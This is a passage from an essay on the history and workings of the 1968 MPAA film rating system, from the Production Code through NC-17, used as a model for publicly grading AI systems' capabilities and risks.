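# Film Ratings as a Model for AI: The 1968 MPAA System and Graded Disclosure of AI Capabilities and Risks

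## What did the film industry replace in 1968, and with what?

On 1 November 1968, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, replaced its Production Code with four public ratings. The code, which the association had enforced since 1934, was a list of things that films could not show. Under the rating system, which is voluntary, the film industry grades films by the age of viewer they suit.

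Governments and companies now face a similar choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can forbid AI systems to produce certain material, or they can allow the systems onto the market with public labels that grade what they can do and how much harm they might cause. The film industry's switch to ratings, a tempting precedent for such labels, was less complete than its reputation suggests. In 1968 the association kept a list of forbidden content, denied its seal of approval to films in the strictest category, and asked cinemas to turn some children away.

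### The Production Code

Film censorship in the United States began with local government. Chicago set up a board under its police department in 1907, and Pennsylvania created the first state board in 1911. By 1926 seven states and over a hundred cities had boards, according to the MPAA's *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the association's anniversary history of its ratings. Their standards varied. Pennsylvania's censors objected to references to pregnancy, because thousands of children in the audience believed that the stork brought babies. New York's board cut a scene in which someone changed a chimpanzee's diaper.

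The studios had no constitutional defence against the censorship boards. In Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio (1915), the Supreme Court had called film exhibition "a business pure and simple", outside the protection of free speech. The studios could not ignore the boards either, because more than 60 percent of domestic sales and almost the whole foreign market lay in territory under official censorship, according to the film historian Richard Maltby in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. They also faced the prospect of more censorship. In 1922 alone, 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*.

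That year the studios formed the trade association that took the name MPAA in 1945, and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. Hays tried to do the censors' work earlier and more cheaply than they did. In 1927 the association issued a list of eleven "Don'ts" and twenty-five "Be Carefuls", which combined the cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. In March 1930 it adopted the longer Production Code, also called the Hays Code.

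*The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, issued by the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, started from the principle that no film should lower the moral standards of its audience. It banned any portrayal of the illegal drug traffic or of sexual relationships between black and white characters. Ministers of religion could not be comic characters or villains. The code also prohibited showing theft, safe-cracking and the dynamiting of trains in detail, so that films would not "teach methods of crime".

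One standard covered every viewer, from small children to adults. In 1930 the drafters considered separating audiences but doubted that it would work. They wrote that films "can with difficulty be confined to certain selected groups" and that adults-only showings in an ordinary cinema were only partly effective. They did suggest that special theatres for adults might one day show stronger films. Maltby treats the absence of a rating system as a business decision. Because the industry chose not to sort its films by rating, it had to make all of them suitable for one mass audience. Writers coped by writing ambiguous lines that an adult would understand and a child would miss.

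Enforcement of the Code hardened in 1934, although Maltby thinks it too simple to say that studios had ignored it until then, since they were already altering films to placate critics. Under the threat of a Catholic boycott, the association created the Production Code Administration that year and put Joseph Breen in charge. David P. Hayes's collated edition, *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, includes the procedure. A studio sent in its script in confidence, and Breen's staff marked where it departed from the Code. The studio then had to submit the finished film before sending the negative to the laboratory for printing. If the staff found a violation, they explained it in writing, and the studio could not release the film until it had made the changes or won an appeal to the association's board of directors.

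A film that passed received a certificate of approval, the Code Seal. Releasing a film without one could bring a $25,000 fine. Losing access to cinemas probably mattered more than the fine, because the major theatre chains, which the studios largely owned, had agreed not to show any film without the Seal, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *1934 June 13* recounts. The association described the arrangement as voluntary, and in a foreword of the 1940s it reported that every major company and 99 percent of the others took part. Such high participation is unsurprising, since the big chains were closed to everyone else.

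Breen's office wrote 26,808 opinions interpreting the Code between 1934 and 1938, according to the film magazine *Filmindia* (1940). In 1939 Breen read the script of the comedy *His Girl Friday* and asked the studio to take out the word "lousy" and any hint that one character was a prostitute. Filmmakers learned to bargain by writing in scenes they expected to lose so that they could keep others they wanted. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* quotes the critic Pauline Kael on this practice, and she gives a lost bordello scene in *Citizen Kane* as an example.

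### Why the Code failed

The Seal had force only while cinemas refused to show films without it. The Supreme Court's 1948 antitrust decision in United States v. Paramount Pictures led the major studios to give up their theatre chains, and independent owners could show what they liked. In *Motion Picture Ratings in the United States*, Richard Mosk lists this loss of control among the main reasons for the Code's collapse, along with changing morals and competition from television. Mosk chaired the industry's rating board when he wrote, so he was hardly a neutral judge of the system that replaced the Code, but his account of the causes of its decline agrees with the others. *The Decline of the Code*, a chapter in a film history, also cites the arrival of more explicit foreign films.

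Hollywood's own distributors began to release films without the Seal. *The Moon Is Blue*, a 1953 comedy considered racy at the time, was one of the first major American films to open without it. In 1959 Breen's successors refused a certificate to *Some Like It Hot*, with its cross-dressing and gangsters, and United Artists released it anyway. The film earned six Oscar nominations and became one of the biggest hits of the year, which made it hard to argue that a studio needed the Seal to make money.

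The association tried relaxing its rules. In 1956 it dropped the ban on interracial relationships and allowed stories about drug addiction, as long as they did not make the habit attractive or show how to get the drugs. In 1961 it replaced its ban on "sex perversion" with a request for restraint and care.

Meanwhile the courts were weakening the government boards that the Code existed to placate. The turning point was a case about *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini in which a peasant girl believes that the stranger who seduces her is Saint Joseph. New York licensed the film in November 1950. It ran for about eight weeks and drew hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. In February 1951 the state's education authorities found it "sacrilegious" and withdrew the licence. The distributor sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ban in *Joseph Burstyn,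 Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). The justices held that films are a form of speech under the First Amendment, even when made for profit, and that the Court would no longer follow Mutual where it conflicted with this. They also objected that "sacrilegious" was too vague a standard for a censor to apply.

Burstyn did not abolish film censorship, and the justices expressly left open whether a state could license films under a clearly drawn obscenity law. Freedman v. Maryland (1965) still let states require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but it made censorship much harder. A board that wanted to stop a film had to persuade a court promptly, and only a court could impose the final ban.

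The two decisions removed much of the Production Code's purpose, though they did not apply to the Code itself, which was a private arrangement between companies. A studio that could beat a state board in court had less reason to censor itself to satisfy the board.

Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Lyndon Johnson, became head of the MPAA in 1966 and immediately had to negotiate over individual words in Warner Bros.' *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, adapted from Edward Albee's play about a savage marriage. He had "screw" removed but allowed "hump the hostess." Austin Film Society's *50 Years Ago Today* (2016) relates that the rest of the strong dialogue survived and the film went out with an advisory label. The same year, *Blow-Up* reached cinemas without the association's approval, and Valenti concluded that the Code no longer worked.

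His first remedy was to revise the Code. The Motion Picture Association of America's *Code of Self-Regulation* (1966), dated 20 September, cut the old pages of rules down to ten short standards. It also made the improvised label official by letting the Code's administrator require a distributor to print "Suggested for Mature Audiences" in a film's advertising, so that parents could decide for themselves. The industry's first regular content label therefore came two years before the ratings, alongside a list of prohibitions.

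### Two decisions on one day

On 22 April 1968 the Supreme Court decided two cases about what governments may keep from children. In one, Ginsberg v. New York, it upheld a state law against supplying minors with material "harmful to minors", on the principle that a state may keep from young people things it could not keep from adults.

The other case came from Texas, where Dallas had set up a board of nine unpaid members in 1965 to classify films as suitable or not suitable for people under 16. A cinema that wanted to show a "not suitable" film needed a special licence. It had to announce the classification in its advertisements and turn away anyone under 16 who came without a parent, guardian or spouse. The penalty was a fine of up to $200, and a cinema could lose its licence for repeated violations.

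The film in dispute was *Viva Maria*, a comedy. Eight board members voted to classify it as not suitable, although only five had watched it, and none gave reasons at the time. Two members later testified that they disliked several scenes between men and women, but conceded that the "sexual promiscuity" they objected to was implied and never shown. The trial judge agreed that two or three features of the film seemed unsuitable and issued an injunction, but he declined the lawyers' request for formal findings, saying he was too busy.

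The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968). Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that it was too vague. It did not define "sexual promiscuity", and it let the board condemn any film that might give young people the impression that such conduct was "acceptable" or "commonly accepted". Marshall reasoned that a filmmaker who cannot tell what the rule means will make only innocuous films to avoid losing the young audience. The harm would spread beyond Dallas, because other towns were already using the ordinance as a model.

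The Texas court had reasoned that Dallas was only classifying films, not suppressing them. Marshall rejected this, writing that vagueness is not "less objectionable because the regulation of expression is one of classification". The city's aim of protecting children did not excuse the vagueness either. New York's law had survived because it defined "harmful to minors" narrowly, in line with the Court's tests for obscenity.

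The vote was 8 to 1, according to Hudson's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas (1968)*. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, complained that the Court had demanded more precise language from Dallas than it could produce itself on the same subject. He had a point, and anyone who has to define graded categories faces the same difficulty. The definitions must be exact enough for makers to predict where their work will fall, but the subject may not allow that precision.

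The two decisions together were worse for the film industry than either alone. Ginsberg established that a state could restrict what children see, while Interstate Circuit rejected only the way Dallas had done it. Every state and city could now write its own, more careful law, creating the patchwork the studios had been fighting since 1907. Dallas had already added a definition of promiscuity to its ordinance in 1966, and it kept its classification board until 1993. Valenti told newspaper publishers in 1969 that the alternative to his ratings was "censorship and/or classification by law".

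It is harder to establish how much the decisions shaped the ratings. They cannot explain the idea of labelling films, which the association had adopted in 1966, but they may explain why it began turning children away. The Dallas ordinance barred under-16s unless a parent, guardian or spouse came too, and the association's R rating, introduced six months after the decisions, set the same rule without the exception for spouses. Other age laws that Marshall cited drew the line at 18 or 21, so the association could have chosen a different age, though the match could still be a coincidence. In any case, a city whose cinemas already followed such a rule had less reason to pass one.

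### The text of the 1968 system

The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) announced the ratings in October 1968. Its official text, *Motion Pictures Rating System (1968)*, sets out four categories.

| Rating | Meaning | Viewers under 16 | Code Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Suggested for general audiences | Admitted | Available |
| M | Suggested for mature audiences: adults and mature young people | Admitted, at parents' discretion | Available |
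| R | Restricted | Admitted only with a parent or adult guardian | Available |
| X | Persons under 16 not admitted | Not admitted | Refused |

The age was 16 for both R and X. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong; Mosk, for one, gives 17 for the original X.

The G and M ratings were only advisory. A ten-year-old could buy a ticket to an M film, and only a parent who had noticed the rating might prevent it. R and X also restricted who could be admitted. The association had no legal power to make cinemas enforce those restrictions, so it depended on the theatre owners, who had helped launch the scheme.

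A film that received an X for its treatment of sex, violence, crime or profanity did "not qualify for a Code Seal", so the Seal still separated approved films from unapproved ones after ratings were introduced. Distributors outside the association did not have to submit their films, but the association expected those who stayed out to apply an X themselves. This gave them a reason to submit a mild film, since the board would give it a better rating than the default X. An X could therefore mean either that reviewers had found the film too strong for children or that no reviewer had seen it, and a parent looking at a poster could not tell which. Because anyone could apply the X, the association could not control what it came to stand for, which later allowed pornographers to take it over.

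Popular histories tend to leave out the document's "Standards for Production", which repeats the 1966 list almost word for word. Films were not to justify evil, sin, crime or wrongdoing, or to demean religion. They were also not to present detailed and protracted brutality, undue exposure of the body, or obscene speech. The same office, renamed the Code and Rating Administration, checked each film against these standards and issued its rating during that review. In this text, the association wrote that it had "extended the Code operation to include" a rating programme, and did not claim to have abolished anything.

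In 1934, a studio whose film broke the standards faced a fine and exclusion from the major cinema chains. In 1968, such a film could open with an X and no Seal, to audiences aged 16 and over. This was a real liberalisation for adults, but the new system was still some way from one that only informed parents.

Accounts of the Code's end give different dates. Mosk says Valenti essentially eliminated it in 1967, while EBSCO's *Motion Picture Association of America Rating System* says he abolished it in 1968. Both dates are too early if the production standards count as part of the Code, as the association's own text implies. The best evidence for when it ended is a digital archive that the MPAA (2018) published for the rating system's fiftieth anniversary. According to its captions, an informational pamphlet for parents had replaced the Production Code "by 1970". The mixture of ratings and prohibitions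 therefore lasted about two years at most, and the purely informational system that people usually have in mind when they cite 1968 came afterwards.

### Bans, labels and access restrictions in AI

Applying this to AI requires distinguishing models from systems. An AI model is a network defined by a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the network performs well. Most people use a model only as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, tools (such as web search or the ability to run programs), safeguards and a user interface. Two companies can build very different systems on the same model.

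A capability is what a system can do when someone pushes it to. Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules that limit what the system will do for a given user. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on capability, safeguards, who uses the system and where. A system that can find security holes in software has the same capability whether a bank's own security team or a criminal gang uses it, but the risk is very different.

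In 1968 the film industry mixed three kinds of rule, which can be called content bans, graded labels and access restrictions. A content ban forbids certain output no matter who asks for it. An example is a rule that no AI system may explain how to make a nerve agent, which closely resembles the 1930 rule against teaching methods of crime. A graded label places a product on an ordered scale and leaves it on the market. For example, an AI system could be publicly rated four out of five for skill at breaking into computer networks, and the rating alone would not stop anyone from using it. An access restriction governs who may obtain a product. A developer who offers that same system only to security firms that have proved their identity is restricting access, whether or not the system carries a label.

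A label, an age restriction and a list of prohibited content can each exist without the others. The M rating was a label without a restriction. The Dallas ordinance combined a label with a restriction, both backed by law. The MPAA's system of November 1968 had four letters for the public, an age rule for R and X, and a list of prohibited content that determined which films got the Seal. Anyone who argues that AI should follow the film industry "from bans to ratings" needs to specify which of these to keep, because the film industry did not drop its list until the letters and the age rule were in place.

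Access restrictions also need someone to enforce them. In 1968, the cinema's ticket seller did this. When an AI system runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can enforce restrictions by refusing or closing accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, so anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards, and nobody controls who uses that copy next.

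## How is a film rated, and who enforces the rating?

The 1968 rating office still rates American films, now under the name Classification and Rating Administration (CARA). It uses five categories instead of the original four. The MPAA, the studios' association, says it renamed M twice, settling on PG in 1972. It added PG-13 in 1984, after parents complained that the PG-rated *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* showed a beating heart torn from a man's chest. In 1990 it replaced X with NC-17.

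| Rating | Official meaning | Who may attend |
|---|---|---|
| G | General audiences | Anyone |
| PG | Parental guidance suggested | Anyone |
| PG-13 | Parents strongly cautioned; some material may be inappropriate for children under 13 | Anyone |
| R | Restricted | Under 17 only with a parent or adult guardian |
| NC-17 | No one 17 and under admitted | Adults only |

PG-13 looks like an age limit but is only a warning. The rating does not stop an eight-year-old from seeing a PG-13 film alone.

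### From finished film to rating

The *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) of the Motion Picture Association (formerly the MPAA) set the procedure and still appear to be current. Every member of the rating board must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child between 5 and 15 when they join and can serve for up to seven years. In 2018 the board had nine members, who came from six states but lived in Los Angeles while they served. The chair at the time, Joan Graves, found recruits through referrals and in places like parent-teacher meetings and hair salons. CARA publishes the names of the chair and senior raters but keeps the others anonymous to shield them from lobbying. Critics have attacked this secrecy.

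A producer or distributor submits the film with a fee that rises with the film's cost and the company's income. The chair may advise on a script or a single scene beforehand, but that advice does not bind the board. Raters sometimes give a film heavy with computer effects a preliminary rating before the effects are ready, but they must see the final cut before the rating counts.

The raters watch the film together, and each fills in a ballot before any discussion so that nobody's first opinion depends on a colleague's. A senior rater announces the result and leads a discussion until the group agrees on a rating. The chair breaks any tie. Finally, each rater completes a second ballot listing the content they think requires that rating.

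Those lists supply the rating descriptor, the short phrase beside the letter. CARA introduced descriptors in 1990 for R films and now writes one for every film above G. The descriptor for *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), a PG-13 film, lists "intense sequences of sci-fi violence", along with bad language and a few crude jokes. A descriptor covers only the content strong enough to justify the rating. An R film whose descriptor mentions only sexual content may also contain PG-13-level violence, so parents can't rely on the descriptor to rule out violence.

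The senior rater then offers the rating to the producer, who can accept it and receive a certificate. A producer who wants a milder rating can cut the film and resubmit it at no extra charge, or appeal. The chair may space out screenings of successive cuts, in case the raters become used to the material. Producers and distributors outside the association can also decline the rating and release the film unrated.

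### What most parents would think

CARA's raters choose the rating that they believe "would best reflect the opinion of most American parents" about whether the film suits their children. The rules include no test of harm, such as whether a scene would frighten a child or teach one to smoke. A film could be harmless to nine-year-olds and still get an R because most parents would object to it.

CARA pays for surveys of parents' views. The latest is the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), for which the research firm PSB Insights questioned 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16 online in November 2025. Averaged across the types of content in each category, 59 percent of parents were very or extremely concerned about sexual content in films their children would see, 45 percent about violence, and 34 percent about profane language.

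One national standard makes sense only if parents around the country roughly agree. In the 2025 survey, concern about sexual content ranged only from 56 to 61 percent across nine regions, and concern about violence from 44 to 47 percent, though some of the regional samples were small (New England had 55 parents). These results show no sign of the regional split that John Fithian, then head of the National Association of Theatre Owners, described in the association's 2018 history. He said that parents on the coasts care more about violence, and parents in the middle of the country care more about sex and nudity.

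A more serious problem is that the survey is partly circular. PSB asked parents how appropriate various kinds of content would be in a PG-13 film, "based on your experience with the PG-13 rating". Parents learned what PG-13 means largely from films that CARA had already rated PG-13, so their answers partly reflect the board's own past decisions. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the board understands parents' views.

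Still, polling suits film ratings, because parents can say whether they want a warning about swearing. It would not work for a label on an AI system's ability to break into computer networks, since public opinion does not affect whether the system can do it.

### One swear word or two

Most of CARA's criteria are loose. A PG-13 film may contain violence, for instance, but "generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence". CARA's rule on the "harsher sexually-derived words", chiefly "fuck", is much more exact.

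A film that uses such a word once, as an expletive, initially requires at least a PG-13. A second use requires an R, as does a single use in a sexual sense. A character in a PG-13 film can therefore say the word once after hitting his thumb with a hammer, but not to describe having sex with his girlfriend.

The raters can override this by a special vote. The film can get a PG-13 if two-thirds of them, or six on a panel of nine, think most American parents would accept that rating because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous.

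The documentary *Bully* (2012), about bullying in American schools, tested the rule. It was rated R for its language, and Harvey Weinstein, whose company distributed it, argued that children should be able to see it without their parents. Fithian insisted that cinemas would enforce the rating. An edited version was later released as a PG-13 with three uses of the word, which the written rule allows only by the special vote. Tim Winter of the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, complained that moving from one use to three "essentially removes the yardstick altogether".

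Parents' answers depend on how the question is worded, so it is hard to say whether the rule matches what they want. In a 2018 survey that Nielsen ran for the Motion Picture Association, 68 percent said the word did not belong in PG-13 films at all. But when Nielsen asked parents to rate descriptions of imaginary films, they switched to an R only at around three uses, on average. In the 2025 survey, 43 percent accepted the word in a PG-13 film and 94 percent in an R. In an earlier survey by the association, 26 percent accepted it in a PG-13 film, so parents may be growing more tolerant of it.

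Parents objected even more to the "N-word", which only 31 percent accepted in a PG-13 film. CARA's rules set no numerical limit for racial slurs and leave them to the raters' judgement, so the system's one precise rule covers a word that parents mind less than the N-word.

### Appeals

Parents rate the films, but appeals go to a board drawn mainly from the studios and cinema companies. The board also has places for independent producers and a few outsiders who know about parents' standards. Members must step aside if they or their employers have an interest in the film, and each company has only one vote.

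The board watches the film, then hears up to 15 minutes from each side and a reply of up to 10 minutes. The producer can ask only for the next less restrictive rating, so an NC-17 film cannot become a PG-13 on appeal. Neither side may mention what the rating would do to the film's earnings or how other countries have rated it. They may cite comparable American films, but the board is warned that such comparisons can mislead.

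To overturn a rating, two-thirds of those voting must find it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the established standards for that rating. Preferring a different rating is not enough. In October 2022 the Classification and Rating Administration announced that a tied vote had upheld the NC-17 for the horror film *Infinity Pool*.

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rated 563 films in 2017. Producers appealed five of the ratings and won one appeal. The volume has changed little since. CARA says in *CARA Appeals Board Upholds 'R' Rating for "The 4:30 Movie"* (2024) that it reviews about 500 to 600 films a year and usually gets fewer than five appeals. Kevin Smith, the director of *The 4:30 Movie*, argued his film's appeal in person and lost. In April 2023, CARA announced that the board had overturned the R for Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City*.

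The association treats the low number of appeals as a sign that filmmakers accept their ratings. Many surely do, but the procedure also discourages appeals. A producer must normally file at least 25 business days before the film opens, and cutting a few seconds may be quicker and safer than trying to persuade two-thirds of an appeals board. Still, producers overturned 165 of the 428 ratings they appealed between 1968 and September 2018, or about 39 percent.

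### What makes a voluntary rating bind

No federal law requires a film to have a rating or a cinema to respect one. The system relies on contracts, trademarks, and the cooperation of cinemas.

While they belong to the association, the big studios must submit every film that they intend to show in American cinemas for a paid run of at least seven days, and they may show it there only with CARA's rating. The members are now Netflix, Paramount, Amazon's studios, Sony, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery, according to the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026). A film that Netflix releases only on its own service is exempt.

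Independent companies do not have to submit their films for rating, but they submitted 75 percent of the films CARA rated in 2017, up from 47 percent in 1969. The association attributes the increase partly to parents' growing reliance on ratings and partly to the larger number of independent films.

Anyone who submits a film also signs an agreement to follow the rules. If a distributor breaks them, the heads of the association and of the theatre owners' group can revoke the film's rating, which forces the distributor to withdraw all rated copies from cinemas. They can also suspend the distributor from the rating system for up to 90 days. Every copy must match the version the raters saw, and an altered version needs its own rating or must go out unrated.

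The five symbols are registered certification marks, a type of trademark that shows a product has met the owner's standards. Nobody may use one without the association's permission. This closes a gap in the association's 1968 system, which let any distributor put an X on its own film.

The association recently used its trademark against Meta, a much larger company. In October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram would filter what users under 18 could see, using standards inspired by PG-13. The association, which had never examined Instagram's system, sent a cease-and-desist letter arguing that the label infringed its trademark and could confuse parents, as Rozen reported for Reuters. The threat was enough to make Meta settle in March 2026, without a court deciding whether it had infringed the mark. Meta agreed to cut back its references to PG-13 and revised its announcement, *Instagram Teen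 Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), to tell readers that the association was not rating any content on Instagram or endorsing its settings.

The Motion Picture Association's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) also require a distributor to get approval for every trailer, poster and social media campaign before the public sees it. The distributor is liable for unapproved material even if it went out by accident or a third party released it. In the year to August 2018, eight reviewers handled more than 68,000 items, including Snapchat filters.

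The reviewers consider more than the rating when they decide which films a trailer can run before. Trailers for R films cannot run before G or PG films, but even a shared rating does not make a trailer suitable for another film's audience. Marilyn Gordon, who runs the advertising office, gave the example of PG-13, which covers both *Harry Potter* films and *The Last Exorcism*.

### Did cinemas turn children away?

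Cinemas enforce the age rules for R and NC-17 films as company policy. In 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, members of Congress proposed writing the ratings into law. The theatre owners' association tried to prevent this by announcing with President Bill Clinton that its members would ask young people for photo identification at R-rated films.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began checking enforcement in 2000. Its contractor recruited teenagers aged 13 to 16 and sent them without a parent to try to buy tickets to R-rated films. They also tried to buy R-rated DVDs, music with an explicit-content warning, and video games that a separate industry board had rated M, meaning suitable for ages 17 and up. In the 2003 round, the teenagers visited 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states, according to the FTC.

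| Survey | Bought a ticket to an R film | Bought an R-rated DVD | Bought an M-rated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 46% | not tested | 85% |
| 2001 | 48% | not tested | 78% |
| 2003 | 36% | 81% | 69% |
| 2006 | 39% | 71% | 42% |
| 2009 | 28% | 54% | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 33% | 38% | 13% |
| 2012 (published 2013) | 24% | 30% | 13% |

In 2000, after more than thirty years of ratings and a year after the promise at the White House, nearly half of the FTC's teenage shoppers still got tickets. By 2012 the share had fallen to about a quarter. The improvement was uneven, and some of the changes between rounds may be due to chance. The FTC found no statistically significant change between 2009 and the winter of 2010–11, when its shoppers made 264 attempts to buy a ticket. A sample that size has a margin of error of around six percentage points either way.

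Whether the teenagers could buy a ticket depended heavily on the cinema. In the same winter, the AMC chain sold tickets to 11 percent of them, while the smaller companies that the FTC grouped as "other" sold to 49 percent. In 2012, AMC sold to 5 percent, according to the FTC.

The surveys cannot show what caused the improvement. The FTC was publishing results by company, and Congress had threatened to legislate, so cinemas and shops had good reasons to train their staff. But music shops were under the same scrutiny and did much worse, selling explicit recordings to 85 percent of the teenagers in 2000 and 47 percent in 2012. Public testing probably helped, but it did not work equally well in every industry with a voluntary label.

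The figures also leave out teenagers who bought a ticket to a PG-13 film and walked into the R film next door, or who watched it later at home. The FTC seems to have done no survey of this kind since the one it published in March 2013. Online and mobile ticket sales have grown a great deal since then, which often leaves the employee who scans the ticket as the only person who can check a customer's age. Fithian conceded in 2018 that this had made the ratings much harder to enforce.

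## What did the ratings do to films and to audiences?

Jack Valenti, who created the ratings, promised that filmmakers could put whatever they liked on the screen and that parents would learn enough about a film to decide whether their children should see it. According to the MPAA's anniversary history, he said in 2004 that a director would "not have to cut a millimeter" of a film, although cinemas might have to turn children away. But filmmakers cut a great deal to avoid the strictest ratings, and the ratings that parents relied on slowly came to allow stronger violence.

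### Cutting films to fit

Evelyn Renold joined the rating board as a student intern in August 1971, resigned after three months, and described the experience in *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*. The board rated 107 films while she was there, and distributors cut 48 of them (45 percent) to the board's specifications to get a milder rating.

The board gave an X to six films from major studios in those months, and only *The Decameron* kept it. United Artists had picked up that film for distribution and had little money at stake. Columbia persuaded the board's chairman, the psychiatrist Aaron Stern, to give *The Last Picture Show* an R without cuts. The other four, including *Dirty Harry* and *Straw Dogs*, got an R only after cuts.

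Renold estimated that an X instead of an R could cost a film up to half its potential revenue. She does not explain how she arrived at the figure, but the studios clearly feared a loss of this kind, because they had begun to write the rating into contracts. A director who had agreed to deliver an R film had to do whatever the board asked. Few directors had the right to approve the final version, so a studio could also negotiate the cuts without them.

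Stern's official position was that a filmmaker could show anything as long as he "pays the price" in the rating. But when a studio sent in a script, a board member usually replied with a list of the troublesome lines, with page numbers, and explained what the studio would have to cut for a milder rating. After one such exchange, the makers of Woody Allen's *Play It Again, Sam* rewrote at least one whole scene. Joseph Breen's office had worked in much the same way under the Production Code, and several of its staff had moved to the new board.

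That autumn Stern began to enforce fixed rules, with odd results. He allowed no sexual intercourse below an X, and no nudity or use of "fuck" below an R. *Journey Through Rosebud*, a tame film about Native Americans, got an X for about ten seconds of lovemaking shot through gauze. Without that scene it dropped two categories, to the level now called PG. *Going Home* got the same mild rating, although in it a boy watches his father murder his mother and later rapes the woman his father plans to marry. Either the film broke none of the rules or its makers had cut around them. A precise rule is fair to filmmakers because they can predict the result, but it also lets them remove exactly what the rule mentions and keep the rest. (AI developers can do the same when they know which tests will grade a system.)

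Renold was hostile to the ratings system, and she observed it for three months under a new chairman who was still making up his rules. Her 45 percent figure does not show how many films distributors cut today. Mosk concedes in his defence of the system that the public does not learn which ratings a film received before its final edit, so outsiders cannot easily find the current figure.

The cuts were also short, often a minute or two at most. Renold doubted that removing a few blows and some spurting blood from *Dirty Harry* protected anyone. But even brief cuts could damage a film. In *Straw Dogs* they nearly eliminated the second of two rapes, and with it, in her view, the meaning of the scene.

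Producers also have reason to avoid the mildest rating. Piepenburg (2018) reports in *Not Yet Rated* that Valenti acknowledged in 1985 that many producers saw a G as the "kiss of death", and that the makers of *Popeye* (1980) added the line "Oh, shit" to avoid one. By her figures, PG-13 films took nearly half of the domestic box office from 1995 until she wrote, while R films took 27 percent, although there were about 70 percent more of them. The rating is not the only reason for the gap, since studios spend heavily on films for a wide audience. Still, producers have an incentive to trim some films and coarsen others to get a rating in the middle of the scale.

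### How the X became a near ban

The 1968 rules allowed cinemas to show X films to adults, but some businesses refused to advertise or show them. By the early 1970s several newspapers rejected advertisements for any X film, and the *Los Angeles Times* grouped all such advertisements together, so that well-reviewed films appeared beside pornography. United Artists bought full-page advertisements for *Last Tango in Paris* partly to avoid this placement. Some drive-in chains and cinemas, notably in the Midwest and the South, would not show X films.

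In the early 1970s, pornographers began to put the X rating on their films, which filmmakers could do without submitting them for review. The MPAA could not stop them because it had not trademarked the letter. Newspapers and television stations that wanted to keep pornography out found it simplest to refuse anything rated X. For the next 15 years, few mainstream filmmakers would accept the rating, as the Los Angeles Times' *X Film Rating Dropped and Replaced by NC-17* (1990) recounts.

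The arrangement broke down when a growing number of serious films went beyond the limits of an R rating. In about a year, 11 films with artistic ambitions were explicit enough for an X, compared with five from 1985 to 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revamped Film Rating System*. One was *The Cook, the Thief, His Wife & Her Lover*, a British film with a stomach-turning ending.

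Directors could usually cut a film to earn an R, but the ratings board told director John McNaughton that the whole tone of *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer* deserved an X and that it could suggest no cuts that would earn an R, according to The Ringer's *Thirty Years Ago, Hollywood Won the Battle Against the X Rating* (2020).

Another was Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!*, in which a man kidnaps an actress and waits for her to love him. The board gave it an X for two sex scenes and some of its language. The distributor, Miramax, appealed the rating and lost, released the film unrated in May 1990 and sued the association in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. Miramax was not a member of the association, but a New York statute required private organisations to apply their standards evenly. The company argued that the board had given milder ratings to similar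 material from the major studios.

Justice Charles Ramos ruled against Miramax. He found that it had not shown the X to be arbitrary or without a rational basis, and he suspected that the lawsuit "may be just publicity". But he spent most of his opinion attacking the association. He wrote that the rating system "censors serious films by the force of economic pressure". He objected that the raters needed no qualification beyond having children, and that they accepted violence more readily than sex. As Piepenburg relates, he concluded that the industry had built the system "to create an illusion of concern for children" while it marketed violent films. His remarks did not oblige the association to change anything, but they were hard to dismiss because he had just ruled in its favour.

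### NC-17

On 26 September 1990 the association replaced the X with NC-17, and this time it protected the symbol. Valenti, who had resisted a change for years, now said that pornography had moved from cinemas to video, so the adults-only category could go back to serving films like *Midnight Cowboy*.

Thirty-one directors had petitioned for a new adults-only rating, to be called A, which would have separated serious films from pornography. The distributor who started the petition wanted it to sit between the R and the X. Valenti instead renamed the top category and left its boundary where it was. Universal had also considered releasing *Henry & June*, about the writers Anaïs Nin and Henry Miller, in an X version for some cities and an R version elsewhere, but the association would not allow two ratings for one film, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that August.

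*Henry & June* became the first NC-17 film and did respectable business, but the new rating then faded. On the day the rating was announced, officials at the *Los Angeles Times* and *The New York Times* would not promise to accept all NC-17 advertising. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, refused to stock anything above an R, and Miramax cut almost 30 minutes from *The Cook, the Thief* to get it onto the shelves. NC-17 films also lost the teenagers who could get into R films because cinemas did not check.

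The Ringer compares two films from 1992. *Bad Lieutenant* kept its NC-17 and earned $2 million in the United States, while *Basic Instinct* was cut just enough to get an R and earned $117 million. This comparison exaggerates the rating's effect, because *Bad Lieutenant* was an art-house film that would probably have played in the same cinemas even with an R. But The Ringer also reports that far more films were re-edited for an R in those years than kept the NC-17, which is better evidence of how much distributors thought an NC-17 would cost them.

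A trademark could keep pornographers from using the symbol. It could not make a newspaper print an advertisement or a shop stock a tape.

### Could a filmmaker simply refuse?

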